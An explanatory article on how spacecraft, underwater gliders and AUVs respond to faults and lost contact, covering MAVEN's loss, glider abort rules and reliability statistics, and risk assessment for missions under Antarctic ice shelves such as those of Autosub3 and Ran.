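NASA lost contact with MAVEN, an orbiter that studied the atmosphere of Mars, on 6 December 2025. The spacecraft was working normally before it passed behind the planet, a routine event that blocked its signal for 20 to 30 minutes, but antennas on Earth found no signal when it was due to reappear. Nobody has shown that a command caused the loss.

Engineers later recovered a fragment of data from recordings of the radio signals. It indicated that MAVEN was in safe mode and rotating 2.7 times per minute, according to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026). MAVEN normally kept its solar panels facing the Sun and turned only when necessary. While it was rotating that fast, the panels could not generate enough power, and normal communication was probably impossible.

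New Horizons spins almost twice as fast during hibernation as MAVEN did, without harm, because its antenna points along the spin axis and so keeps facing the same way, and because it uses nuclear power instead of solar panels. The spin endangered MAVEN because its safe mode depended on controlling the craft's orientation.

The team sent commands to restart MAVEN's computer without knowing whether it could receive them. Scientific American (2026) reports that the Curiosity rover also looked for the orbiter from the surface of Mars on two days in mid-December but did not find it. Tracking data had suggested that MAVEN's orbit might have changed.

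On 3 June 2026 NASA announced that MAVEN was unrecoverable and that the mission had ended after more than 11 years at Mars. A review board concluded that the spacecraft's rotation had let its batteries drain, cutting off power to the radio. The cause of the rotation was still under investigation, and NASA expected the board's final report later in 2026.

A command-loss timer can restore contact only if the spacecraft still has the power and control to carry out the default response, so it would have been little help against such a fast failure. The batteries would probably have been empty before a countdown of several days ended, and switching antennas or receivers would not have stopped the rotation.

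### Keeping the engine running during orbit insertion

During most of a mission, a needless safe mode costs time. During orbit insertion, when a spacecraft brakes to enter orbit around a planet, it can cost the mission. The craft arrives faster than the planet's escape speed,

v = √(2GM / r)

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the planet's mass and r is the distance from its centre. The engine has to slow the craft below this speed while it is near the planet. If the engine stops too soon, the craft flies past and continues around the Sun.

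Cassini fired its engine for about 96 minutes to enter orbit around Saturn on 1 July 2004, when signals took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. If a fault response had stopped the engine after ten minutes, controllers would have learned of it about 94 minutes after the burn began. Even an immediate reply would have reached Cassini at about 178 minutes, 82 minutes after the burn should have ended.

Morgan draws on requirements that JPL engineers wrote for Cassini. Under these requirements, if a fault interrupts an ordinary sequence, the software cancels it and leaves people to restart it. A critical sequence instead waits for the fault response to finish and then continues by itself. If the response does not interfere with the critical sequence, the two can run at the same time.

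Operators can also use a software setting to disable individual monitors and responses for a particular event. Before a braking burn, they can disable a response that would shut down the engine and keep one that would help the burn continue. Cassini could complete its burn with a spare main engine if the first one failed.

Disabling a response means accepting more risk to the equipment. During a routine course correction, a high temperature reading might justify stopping the engine, because the team could repeat the manoeuvre later. During orbit insertion, it may be better to continue despite the same reading, even if the engine is damaged. Once the craft is safely in orbit, it can again wait for operators, who can restore the usual protections.

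### New Horizons ten days before Pluto

An overload put New Horizons into safe mode on 4 July 2015, just early enough for its team to recover. Planned observations stopped for about three days while engineers restored normal operations. A signal took about four and a half hours to travel one way, so even with uninterrupted contact and instant replies, the team could have completed only eight exchanges in those three days.

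The lost observations mattered less because New Horizons was still about 12 million km from Pluto and had yet to take its most valuable pictures. It later passed within 12,500 km of the surface, where the same camera could resolve details almost a thousand times smaller.

The team had expected to need about four days to recover from an unfamiliar fault, so a similar fault after 10 July could have kept New Horizons out of action until after the flyby on 14 July. The spacecraft could not slow down or turn around for another attempt. Engineers had therefore prepared an "encounter mode" for the flyby, in which the software would try to correct a fault and return to the planned observations without waiting for instructions from Earth.

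## What gliders and underwater vehicles do when contact is lost

The software on a deep-space craft can treat several days without a command as a fault. An underwater glider loses contact on every dive, so its software must tolerate hours without contact and still detect an emergency. Gliders are slow AUVs with no propeller that move by changing their buoyancy and can stay at sea for months. When a glider is slightly heavier than the water, it sinks, and its wings turn part of that motion into forward travel. When it is slightly lighter, it rises and its wings again carry it forward.

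### Diving and calling home

Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operations Manual* (2010) describes the working cycle of a common model, which is 1.5 metres long and travels at about 0.4 metres per second:

1. To dive, a pump draws seawater into the nose, and the battery pack slides forward to tilt the glider down by about 26 degrees.
2. The glider moves up and down between set depths, estimating its position from its heading and motion since the last satellite fix.
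3. At a set time or place it surfaces and inflates an air bladder in its tail, which lifts the antenna out of the water.
4. It gets a GPS fix. The software assumes that any error in its estimate came from the current, and allows for that current on the next leg.
5. It contacts a computer ashore by satellite, sends data and collects new orders.
6. It dives again.

A glider's pilot reviews its data and sends it commands. Pilots of the Spray, a glider developed at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, queue commands on a web page (Rudnick, Davis and Sherman, 2016, *Spray Underwater Glider Operations*). The glider collects them when it surfaces, usually every three to six hours.

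According to a Slocum log from March 2026 (Rutgers, 2026), when the glider surfaces, the pilot can let the mission resume, end it, keep the glider at the surface for five more minutes, or have it reload the files that contain its route and depths. In the manual's sample mission, the glider waits up to five minutes at each waypoint and continues the mission if the pilot doesn't step in.

### What makes a Slocum abort

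A Slocum mission is a text file that lists behaviours in order of priority, with the abort rules at the top. Most of the settings below come from the manual's sample mission. The battery limits come from Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum G2 Glider Operators Training Guide* (2012).

| Trigger | Setting | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Too deep | Below 1,000 metres, checked every 10 seconds | Abort and surface |
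| Stuck at one depth | No change for two minutes | Abort and surface |
| Low battery | Below 10 volts, or 9 for lithium batteries | Abort and surface |
| Leak | A moisture sensor falls below 2 volts (normally 2.5) | Abort and surface |
| No contact | 20 minutes | Surface, try to call, then continue the mission |
| No sign of having surfaced | No GPS fix or pilot's keystroke for 7,000 seconds | Abort and surface |
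| Unreliable software | The glider can no longer trust its main program | Surface using only the basic device software, then wait for the pilot |
| No response from the software | A hardware timer runs out | A separate circuit releases a weight |

In an ordinary abort, the software stops following the mission file, makes the glider as buoyant as it can and turns on every radio and locating device. Once the glider surfaces, the pilot can find out what happened and start a new mission. The Southwest Fisheries Science Center's *Slocum Glider Pilot Reference* lists a command, "why?", that prints the reason for the last abort.

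Such an abort often interrupts a deployment without ending it. A log from Rutgers (2024) shows that a glider had aborted nine times since its last reset. An error in one of its surfacing behaviours caused the latest abort, on 5 September, but three days later the glider was on a mission again and making a routine surfacing.

The hardware timer runs longer than the software limit, so if the software still works, it can bring the glider up before the timer releases the weight. A glider that has dropped its weight has to go home for a new one. The manual gives the timer's length as 18 hours in one passage and as a choice of 2 or 16 hours in another. The 7,000-second software limit is just under 2 hours, and the 13.5-hour limit in the later training guide is under 16.

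### Weights, wires and beacons

A propeller-driven AUV is usually slightly buoyant, so it drifts upwards when its motor stops. A glider has to be denser than water to descend. If a Slocum loses all power on the way down, a brake holds its pump in place, so the glider keeps sinking.

As a last resort, the glider can drop a 470-gram lead weight from its tail. A nickel-alloy link, called a burn wire, holds the weight against a spring. To release the weight, the glider passes a current through the wire, which corrodes away in about 15 minutes in salt water or four hours in fresh water. The circuit needs ions in the water to work, so the weight cannot drop while the glider is on deck.

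Dropping the lead weight, which displaces about 41 cubic centimetres of water, adds roughly 430 grams of lift. That is enough to overcome a pump stuck in its full diving position, which makes the glider about 250 grams too heavy. It can also offset a small leak, but a neutrally buoyant glider that takes on more than about 0.43 litres of water will sink even after dropping the weight.

Some other underwater vehicles hold a drop weight with an electromagnet. If the power fails, the weight drops without a command. But the magnet uses power continuously, and one that drew one watt would use up the 7.8 megajoules in a Slocum's battery in 90 days. A simpler alternative is a link of two metals that corrodes in seawater and needs no battery, but it releases the weight after a set time whether or not anything is wrong.

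The burn wire uses almost no energy until it is triggered, but it needs power to work. The Slocum therefore has a separate emergency battery, which runs the timer, the burn wire and a locator beacon if the main supply fails. The beacon uses Argos, a satellite system that can locate a transmitter to within about 100 metres. Southwest Fisheries Science Center's *Glider Pilot Tools* tells pilots to check Argos when a glider misses a call.

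A separate beacon is useful because a glider can be working normally except for its communications. In October 2011 a Seaglider, another common model, lost contact a day after its launch near an underwater volcano off El Hierro in the Canary Islands. Engineers had replaced its satellite modem in July and its antenna the day before launch. Brito, Smeed and Griffiths (2014), in *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems*, report that searchers looked along its track the next day and listened for it three days after that, without success. An expert panel judged modem failure the most likely explanation, with a probability of 46 percent. If the modem did fail, the glider may have kept surfacing on schedule with no way to report its position.

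### Why the hardware timer is more than another software check

A software check works only if the program is running, the sensor is correct and somebody foresaw the fault. Adding another check to the same program can cover another fault, but it does little if the program stops or the sensor is wrong. The manual warns operators never to launch a glider with a simulation file left over from bench tests. That file can replace real sensor readings with simulated ones, which could prevent both the depth check and the leak check from detecting a real problem.

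Like a spacecraft's command-loss timer, the hardware timer acts unless something resets it, so it does not have to detect the fault. It has its own circuit, so it can release the weight even if the program has crashed or the processor is dead. A GPS fix or a keystroke from the pilot resets it. Both indicate that the glider has reached the surface, so a program stuck in a loop under water would not reset the timer.

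Suppose the software fails to bring a sinking glider up in 1 in 100 cases, and the weight fails to drop in 1 in 20. If the failures are independent, both happen in 1 in 2,000 cases. If a single flat battery would cause both failures, the weight adds no protection against that fault, so the emergency battery is as important as the weight.

The timer is still not fully independent of the software, because a program that wrongly registered GPS fixes could probably keep resetting it. The release can also fail unnoticed, because normal missions don't use it. Technicians following the checklist in Teledyne Webb Research's *Slocum Glider Operators Guidebook* measure the emergency battery's voltage and check that the weight has not seized.

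The software can also start the burn wire itself. On 30 June 2022, a glider aborted its mission because of a leak in its forward compartment. A log that began about six hours later records that the software had started burning the wire (Rutgers, 2022).

### How often gliders finish their missions

*Underwater Glider Reliability and Implications for Survey Design* (Brito, Smeed and Griffiths, 2014) gives the most detailed independent figures. It covers 205 missions by 56 gliders from 12 European laboratories, mostly between 2008 and 2012. None of the laboratories had developed the gliders they used. A mission lasted from launch to recovery and counted as aborted only if a technical problem ended it early, so a software abort that the pilot fixed at sea did not count.

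Sixty-three missions ended early and ten gliders were lost, so at least 53 of the aborted missions ended with the glider recovered. This is good evidence that surfacing usually works. Five of the ten lost gliders were Seagliders in polar waters, where rescue is difficult.

Leaks were the most common cause, with 15 cases, followed by nine power failures and six pump failures. Leaks ended 8.6 percent of Slocum missions and 2.4 percent of Seaglider missions. Brito and colleagues suggest that users opened their Slocums more often, which disturbed the seals, while the manufacturer usually serviced the Seagliders.

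A survival curve shows the chance that a mission is still running without an abort after a given time. Many missions end on schedule, and nobody knows how long those gliders would have lasted. The study handled this with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies together the shares that survive each failure:

S = (n₁ − d₁)/n₁ × (n₂ − d₂)/n₂ × …

Here n is the number of gliders still at sea just before a failure and d is the number that fail. Suppose ten gliders set out and one aborts on day 5. Three come home as planned on day 10, and one of the remaining six aborts on day 20. The chance of lasting 20 days is 9/10 × 5/6, or 75 percent. Dividing the eight gliders that never failed by ten would give 80 percent, which is too high because three of them were at sea for only 10 of the 20 days.

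If the failure rate λ is constant, the curve has a simple formula:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

The Seagliders in the study had 19 aborts in 2,514.5 days at sea, or 0.00756 per day. At that rate, the expected number of aborts in 90 days is 0.68, so a Seaglider had about a 51% chance (e^(−0.68)) of completing a 90-day mission without one.

The same calculation for all the deep-diving gliders gives 41 percent, although the measured curve shows about 50. The difference arises because failures were more common in roughly the first 15 days, and many missions were short, which pushed up the average rate. Shallow gliders had a 59 percent chance of completing 30 days. (The paper's conclusion swaps the figures for deep and shallow gliders, but its calculations agree with the abstract.)

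A survey that must not have gaps needs spare gliders, because a deep glider had a 73 percent chance of failing within 180 days. If N gliders fail independently, the chance that at least one lasts 180 days is 1 − 0.73^N, so the survey needs ten gliders to reach 95 percent.

### The Spray's better record

Rudnick and colleagues, who develop and operate the Spray glider, called these results "rather grim" and published their own. Over 297 missions totalling 28,091 days, a Spray had an 83 percent chance of going 100 days without a critical problem. They lost nine gliders, about one for every 8.6 years of operation.

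The two studies measured different things. The Spray team counted critical problems even when the glider finished its mission, which makes its figure stricter, but it left out missions shorter than five days, including 28 that it had cut short because of early trouble. Counting all 28 as failures would lower the 100-day figure to about 76 percent, still far above the European result. The Spray may be a better design, but its operators also knew it well and often worked close to home. The comparison therefore supports their claim that experts can run gliders reliably, but a new owner should probably plan on results closer to the European figures.

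Newer data show how much gliders are used, but they are less useful for measuring reliability because they do not separate missions that ended early from those that ended as planned. *Hurricane Glider Coordination*, from the US ocean-observing programme IOOS, reports that nine US Navy gliders spent 954 days at sea in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, an average of 106 days each. IOOS counts 79 glider missions in that season's campaign. The longest deployment in the Gulf's 2025 fleet lasted 166 days, according to GCOOS's *FY2027 Budget Puts IOOS at Risk*. Caracciolo found that about two-thirds of missions in the international OceanGliders programme last less than 40 days, but that figure also does not separate early endings from planned ones.

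NOAA AOML's *Successfully Completed! 2025 Hurricane Season Deployments (Missions 65 through 70)* lists six Seagliders, all recovered. This is encouraging but weak evidence of progress, because at the European loss rate of about 5 percent per mission, all six would return 74 percent of the time.

### What an abort costs

A false software abort may delay the mission by only a few hours if a pilot is available to restart it, while a false weight release ends the mission and requires a boat to recover the vehicle.

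Choosing how long a vehicle should wait without contact before aborting involves the same compromise as setting a command-loss timer. *TWR AUV Course notes 2010* (2010) advises setting the no-contact abort late enough for the mission's other instructions to take effect first.

An abort also leaves the glider unable to steer, because it moves forward only while diving or climbing. In February 2025 a glider on its first deployment aborted off southern California because of a leak. NOAA Fisheries' *Field Testing* reports that it drifted overnight before a fishing vessel picked it up. A current of half a metre per second carries a glider about 22 km in 12 hours.

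Ships are another danger. A glider that spends ten minutes at the surface after each six-hour dive is there about 3 percent of the time, but after an abort it stays at the surface, floating low in the water and hard to see. People can also take it, as happened in December 2016, when a Chinese navy crew seized a US Navy glider in the South China Sea while an American ship was trying to recover it. China returned the glider five days later.

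### When floating up is the wrong default

Surfacing is usually right for a leaking glider, because it may soon be too heavy to rise. Surfacing makes less sense when the fault doesn't affect the hull or pump. In a busy shipping lane or a fast surface current, a glider may be safer if it keeps diving. Under sea ice, it may be unable to surface.

One Spray glider lost its tail fin, probably to fishing gear, and could no longer steer. Its pilots had it dive less often to save energy, and it kept collecting data as a drifting float until a research ship happened to be in the area. It stayed out for 375 days, the longest glider mission its operators knew of. An automatic weight release would have left it at the surface for the rest of the mission.

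Light surface water can also keep a glider from surfacing. The *SGX documentation* (2024) from the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory says that the latest Seaglider can change its volume by about 800 cubic centimetres. It typically needs 250 to dive and 150 to lift its antenna clear of the water. The other 400 allow for differences in density, at about 70 for each kilogram per cubic metre. If fresh water from rivers or melting ice makes the surface layer 8 kilograms per cubic metre lighter than the deep water, the glider needs 560 for the density difference, more than the 400 available. Its pilots then have to reballast it before launch or accept a slower dive, or it may stop rising before its antenna reaches the air.

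## Underwater vehicles lost under ice and in the deep ocean

When a layer of fresh water keeps a glider from reaching the surface, its pilots may be able to free it by making it lighter. Under an ice shelf, the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, a lighter vehicle only presses harder against the ice. Shelves are typically 180 metres thick at their seaward edge, far too thick for an icebreaker to break through to a vehicle trapped below.

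### Why floating up fails under an ice shelf

In open water, aborting to the surface is a good fail-safe because a vehicle that is lighter than the water it displaces will rise even with a failed computer and a jammed rudder. A ship can then look for it. Under an ice shelf, the vehicle has to travel back to open water, so its battery, motor, steering and navigation must all keep working. From 15 km inside the ice edge, at 1.7 metres per second, the trip takes almost two and a half hours.

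A fault that is harmless elsewhere can cause the loss of a vehicle under an ice shelf. In 1999 a software bug left Autosub1, a British AUV, circling at its working depth in the North Sea, where its ship found it by listening for its acoustic beacon. *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) uses this case to show how an expert might rate the same fault in different places. The example puts the chance of losing the vehicle at 0.1 percent in open water, 10 percent under sea ice and 70 percent under shelf ice. The difference comes mostly from the chance of rescue.

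A robot on a cable might retrieve a vehicle stranded within a few hundred metres of the ice front. Farther in, a team could drill through the ice with hot water, but would need the vehicle's exact position and a great deal of money. *Robotic exploration beneath the ice* (King, 2021) states that there are no rescue plans for an AUV trapped under ice.

### Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf

The National Oceanography Centre (NOC) in Southampton, England, sent Autosub2 under Antarctica's Fimbul ice shelf in early 2005. On its first mission there, the vehicle went 25 km in, mapped the seabed on the way in and the underside of the ice on the way out, and returned safely.

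Its next mission, number 383, ended on 16 February about 15 km from the shelf's edge, under 250 metres of ice. The National Oceanography Centre's *Missing in Action* reports that the acoustic beacon gave the team the vehicle's exact position. The ship could get no closer than the shelf's edge, so the beacon's signal must have travelled about 15 km. But the team could not reach the vehicle and had to abandon it.

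The board of inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 had no vehicle to examine, so it estimated how likely each possible failure was to have caused the loss (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). Griffiths and Trembanis add that the experts met and agreed on a single judgement, and warn that this method can lead to groupthink, in which members of a group talk each other into the same view.

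The board concluded that an abort command and a loss of power were equally likely causes. An abort would have sent the vehicle up against the ice. A loss of power would probably have done the same, since most propeller-driven AUVs float up when the motor stops. In terms of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | abort) / P(evidence | power loss)

If the vehicle was equally likely to end up where it did in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the position doesn't help distinguish them. The team could use the beacon to locate Autosub2 but not to determine why it had stopped.

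The inquiry's result means there was about an even chance that the safety system stranded the vehicle. Even if it did, the abort was not necessarily a false alarm, since the fault that triggered it might also have kept the vehicle from returning.

The board also judged when the underlying fault had probably arisen. It assigned a probability of 52 percent to manufacturing or assembly, 25 percent to maintenance, 14 percent to design, 7 percent to operations and 1 percent to external factors. These percentages are the experts' opinions rather than counts of past failures, but the emphasis on assembly is plausible because an AUV has so many electrical connections. If a vehicle had 500 connections and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being faulty, the chance of at least one bad connection would be 39 percent.

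Strutt reports that better quality control during assembly, especially of connectors and wiring harnesses, would improve reliability most, followed by better maintenance. The board found the team's engineering sound but called its lack of formal risk assessment a major management weakness. The board's main recommendations included developing a risk management strategy suited to an AUV group and analysing reliability before future campaigns.

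An inquiry can explain a loss much better when the vehicle is recovered. Autosub2's successor, Autosub3, later went missing in the Celtic Sea, where its emergency beacon gave an estimated position. The National Oceanography Centre's *Loss and return of Autosub 3* reports that the team had to leave it on the seabed for a few weeks until another ship could recover it. A faulty navigation sensor had sent the vehicle in the wrong direction, and it had hit the seabed and become tangled in a discarded fishing net. An expert panel with only the estimated position would have had little reason to conclude that this was what happened.

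### Asking experts about every past fault

The centre next wanted to send Autosub3 under Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica, but it had almost no record from which to calculate the risk. Griffiths and Trembanis noted in 2007 that only two AUVs had attempted missions under an ice shelf and that both had been lost.

*Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) lists 67 faults in 2,184 km of open-water travel by Autosub3, about one every 33 km. At that rate, a vehicle travelling 60 km under the ice would have about two faults. Many would be trivial, such as a damaged sensor, so the team needed to know which ones would stop the vehicle from returning.

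It sent a list of 63 faults to outside experts and asked them to estimate, for each fault, the probability that it would lead to the loss of the vehicle in four environments. Ten experts took part, and the published results give figures for eight of them. Averaging those figures gives:

| Environment | Average chance that a fault leads to loss |
|---|---|
| Open water | 2% |
| Coastal water | 3% |
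| Sea ice | 11% |
| Ice shelf | 26% |

The experts disagreed widely. For the ice shelf, their individual averages ran from 7 to 39 percent. The researchers divided them into optimists and pessimists and built a separate model for each group. Within a group, they combined the estimates for each fault with a weighted average:

p = Σ wᵢ pᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is one expert's estimate and wᵢ is that expert's weight. Keeping the groups separate preserved their disagreement, but the optimistic model for ice shelves used estimates from only two experts.

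Both groups thought some ordinary-looking faults were very likely to cause a loss. On one mission, a recovery line came loose and jammed the propeller, and the optimists gave that a 98 percent chance of causing a loss under an ice shelf. On another mission in July 2005, a network failure made the vehicle abort to the surface. Later tests found badly made joints in the wiring harnesses, the kind of assembly fault that the Autosub2 inquiry had considered most likely. The pessimists gave this fault an 84 percent chance of causing a loss.

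The experts had little to calibrate their estimates against. They read in the questionnaire that both vehicles sent under ice shelves had been lost. This was relevant but may have raised their estimates. Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010), in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, acknowledge that such assessments depend on subjective judgement and expert knowledge as much as on statistics.

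### Turning faults into a survival curve

An ordinary Kaplan–Meier curve, like those used for gliders, would have been useless here. Autosub3 had returned from every mission in the record, so the curve would have shown a 100 percent chance of survival at every distance. The researchers changed the formula so that a fault could count as part of a loss:

S(r) = (1 − P₁/n₁) × (1 − P₂/n₂) × …, for all faults up to distance r

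P is the experts' probability that the fault would have caused a loss, and n is the number of records that extend at least as far as the fault. Suppose 50 records reach 20 km and a fault there has an 80 percent chance of causing a loss. That fault multiplies the survival probability by 1 − 0.8/50, or 0.984.

In the optimists' model for an ice shelf, survival fell by about 10 percentage points in the first 30 km and by only 2 more over the next 70. Many faults, in other words, appeared early. If the vehicle spent its first 30 km in open water near the ship, the team could catch those faults while rescue was still possible. The chance of surviving the next 70 km under ice would then be

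0.88 / 0.90 = 98%

The team called this first stretch the monitoring distance. It reduces risk only if the failure rate falls during the mission. If the rate is constant, a vehicle that has just completed 30 km is as likely to fail in the next 70 km as one that has just been launched.

The curve also depends on where each fault is placed along the route. The fault list given to the experts included the length of each mission but not the distance at which each fault occurred. If the model used those lengths, a fault from the first hour of a long mission would count as a late one, and the curve would understate the risk early in a mission.

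### The owner's limits for Pine Island Glacier

The centre separated the decision on acceptable risk from the calculation of risk. Its director, as the vehicle's owner, set the highest acceptable probability of loss, based on the cost of the vehicle, its operation and its replacement. The lead scientist, Adrian Jenkins of the British Antarctic Survey, listed the missions he wanted. The technical team calculated the combined risk of those missions, which could go ahead only if that risk was below the director's limit.

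Jenkins gave a minimum and a desirable set of missions, each with a version for the case where sea ice covered the water in front of the glacier. The estimates run from the optimists' figure to the pessimists':

| Set of missions | Owner's limit | Estimated risk of loss | Monitoring distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum, with sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
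| Desirable, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Desirable, with sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The risk for every set was far above its limit, even in the optimists' estimates. To reduce it, the team redesigned an actuator that had flooded on mission 402 and removed that mission's faults from the model. It also added the monitoring distance, which even at 48 km was a small part of the vehicle's 400 km range.

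The revised figures were probably too favourable. Mission 402 had also suffered a motor fault, which recurred on the next mission, so fixing the actuator did not justify excluding all of mission 402's faults. The calculation also assumed that Autosub3 would complete ten more short missions without a fault. It had four faults in four missions during its last trials before Antarctica, in June 2008, and the centre's own experts gave one of those faults a 67 percent chance of causing the vehicle's loss under an ice shelf. Brito and Griffiths do not say whether the monitoring distances met the limits under the pessimists' estimates or only under the optimists'.

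The process was still a clear improvement on sending the vehicle and hoping it would return. It required the director to state how much risk was acceptable before anyone knew the answer, and it led to a specific precaution. Critics could also examine and dispute each assumption.

### The collision on mission 431

The ship reached Pine Island Bay in January 2009 and found no sea ice, which was unusual. After a test dive, Autosub3 completed three missions, travelling about 60 km under the ice on each.

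Mission 431 was supposed to go 60 km under the glacier. At 55 km the vehicle failed to avoid an obstacle and hit the ice, which damaged its nose and some of its sensors. The software ended the mission, and the vehicle turned back and reached the meeting point in open water. Floating up, a response designed for open water, would probably have left it pinned beneath the glacier, as Autosub2 may have been.

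The monitoring distance could not have prevented this, because a run in open water reveals leaks, bad connections and failing motors but does not test whether the vehicle can steer around ice.

The mission had also found a ridge about 300 metres high on the seabed, and Jenkins asked for two more missions to study it. Three of the centre's own experts judged that the collision had had a 58 percent chance of causing a loss. The team added this to the model and fitted a smooth curve, known as a Weibull curve, to the results:

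S(r) = exp(−(r / 3055)^0.5716)

The distance r is in kilometres. An exponent below 1 means that the failure rate falls with distance, so monitoring helps. The risk between the end of the monitored stretch, at distance m, and the end of the mission, at distance r, is

risk = 1 − S(r) / S(m)

Brito and Griffiths report a risk of about 5 percent for each mission, or 9 percent for the two together, with 48 km of monitoring and 100 km under the ice. But the formula gives those results only if the 100 km includes the monitored stretch:

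| How the 100 km is counted | m | r | Risk per mission | Risk for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including the monitored 48 km | 48 km | 100 km | 5% | 9% |
| All of it under the ice | 48 km | 148 km | 8% | 15% |

The higher figures fit the plan better, because the scientists had asked for about 100 km under the ice on each mission. The vehicle travelled 157 km on one and 167 km on the other, including the parts in open water. The director might have approved the missions anyway, since even 15 percent was below the 20 percent limit for the whole desirable programme. But that limit also had to cover the missions already completed, so the margin was smaller than it appeared.

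After repairs and a 27 km test, Autosub3 completed both missions, bringing its distance under the ice during the campaign to 510 km. Brito and Griffiths credit its survival to reliability gained through years of improvements. Luck probably also played a part, since the centre's experts thought the collision more likely than not to end in a loss. The successful return is weak evidence that the model was accurate, because a vehicle would return from four campaigns in five if its risk of loss were 20 percent, and from half of them if the risk were 50 percent.

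The centre used the process again at Pine Island Glacier in 2013, according to *A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss*.

### Waiting for permission to go under

Before the first Antarctic season of nupiri muka, an AUV run by the Australian Maritime College in Tasmania, its team held a three-day workshop with experts in polar AUVs. King describes the procedure the team now uses:

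1. Where possible, the AUV first makes a rehearsal dive along the planned route and turns back just before the ice edge.
2. For the real mission, it spirals down directly below the ship, which keeps navigation errors small and the acoustic link strong.
3. It circles there until a person sends an acoustic command to proceed.
4. It heads under the ice. If a fault appears or a reading goes outside its limits, it returns to the place where it was circling.
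5. It also returns there after reaching the end of its route.

If no command arrives in the third step, the AUV eventually stops waiting and stays available for new instructions or recovery. A Slocum glider, in its sample mission, instead continues if its pilot doesn't respond. Both defaults make sense, because continuing poses little risk to a glider in open water, but an AUV that goes under an ice shelf with an undetected fault may never come back.

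The team also lengthened its missions gradually. At the Sørsdal Glacier in 2019, nupiri muka went 200 metres under the shelf, then 500 and 700. Near Thwaites Glacier the following year, it worked up from 1 km under sea ice to 30 km. A rehearsal can reveal a wrong setting or a human error, but it cannot show what lies under the ice, where the depth may never have been measured.

### Ran at the Dotson Ice Shelf

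Ran, a 7.5-metre AUV owned by the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, had a much longer record under ice than either Autosub. In 2022 it made the first detailed maps of the underside of an ice shelf, at Dotson in West Antarctica, travelling up to 17 km into the cavity under the shelf. The survey took 27 days and covered 1,000 km (National Oceanography Centre, 2024). It must have been a series of dives, not the single mission that source describes, because the University of Gothenburg's *Ran* gives the vehicle's maximum as 300 km and 36 hours per dive.

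The acoustic link between the underwater vehicle Ran and its ship reached only 2 to 3 km. At its usual speed of 4 knots, Ran would leave that range within about 25 minutes and then follow its programmed route without contact, sometimes for more than a day. Its navigation error was less than 0.08 percent of the distance travelled, or less than 240 metres over 300 km.

The team returned in early 2024 to repeat the survey and look for changes. On the expedition's last planned dive, Ran did not appear at the meeting point. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* says that the Korean icebreaker Araon broke off its journey home to help, but the searchers found nothing using acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones.

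Accounts differ on where and when Ran was lost. The university's first statement discusses Thwaites Glacier, where Ran had made several successful dives that January. But Anna Wåhlin, who led the project on board, told the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration that the last mission's target was the Dotson Ice Shelf and that Ran was very likely still beneath it. This settles the location, because Thwaites was the expedition's general destination. The Collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February, while later university pages say January. January is the better choice because the university owned the vehicle and has repeated that date, though the difference may be only a few days.

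"All we know is that something unexpected happened under the ice," Wåhlin said. She suspected that Ran had got into trouble and that something had then kept it from getting out. Autosub2's team knew their vehicle's position, but Ran's team heard no signal. Its beacon could have failed, it could have been too far away, or the ice could have blocked the sound.

Wåhlin said that more than 40 missions under ice had given the team confidence. That record was encouraging, but it could not show that the risk was low. If every mission carried the same risk p, the chance of returning from 40 in a row would be

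(1 − p)⁴⁰

If the risk of loss were 7 percent per mission, the chance of 40 safe returns in a row would still be about 5 percent, so 40 safe returns cannot rule out a risk almost that high. Some missions were also more dangerous than others. The team started near the seabed and outside the ice, and only later sent Ran close to the underside of the shelf, so success on the easier dives is weaker evidence about the risk of the harder ones.

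The team had accepted that Ran might be lost. Wåhlin called this a likely end for the vehicle and preferred it to letting Ran gather dust in a garage.

The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* announces a successor, Ran II, due for delivery in the winter of 2026/2027. It will have the same capacity as Ran, with better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies". Both upgrades are sensible for a vehicle that has to find its own way out, but nobody can say whether they would have prevented the loss of Ran, because its cause is unknown.

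### Rescue through sea ice in the Weddell Sea

Sea ice is less of a barrier, because a ship may be able to break through it. The Bayesian study therefore combines the thickness of the ice and the area it covers with the ship's ability to break it when estimating the risk to an AUV. A fault that only delays the AUV's recovery when the ship is a strong icebreaker can lead to its loss when the ship is a weak one.

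An expedition to the Weddell Sea in 2019 had one rescue and one loss within a month. Lu's *Voyage to Antarctica* describes how the South African ship Agulhas II lost contact with AUV 9 on 15 January, during a trial under an ice floe. The ship cut into old ice 6 to 10 metres thick until it picked up the vehicle's signal again. The crew then sent down a remotely operated vehicle, which found AUV 9 quickly, but AUV 9 began to sink during the rescue. After several attempts, the crew got it back on board on 19 January, and it was working again five days later.

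On 10 February the team launched another vehicle, AUV 7, to look for the wreck of Ernest Shackleton's ship Endurance. The team planned for Agulhas II to break through the ice and meet the vehicle along its route to check on it. AUV 7 exchanged several short acoustic signals with the ship and then went silent. The crew searched the most likely positions but gave up on 13 February as the ice worsened.

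The difference was due only partly to the ship's ability to reach a lost vehicle. The crew could also pick up a signal from AUV 9, but they had to guess where to break the ice for AUV 7. In 2022 another expedition found the Endurance with underwater vehicles connected to the ship by fibre-optic cable.

### ABE and Nereus

A vehicle can be lost in the deep ocean even without ice above it. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts lost two well-known vehicles in ice-free water.

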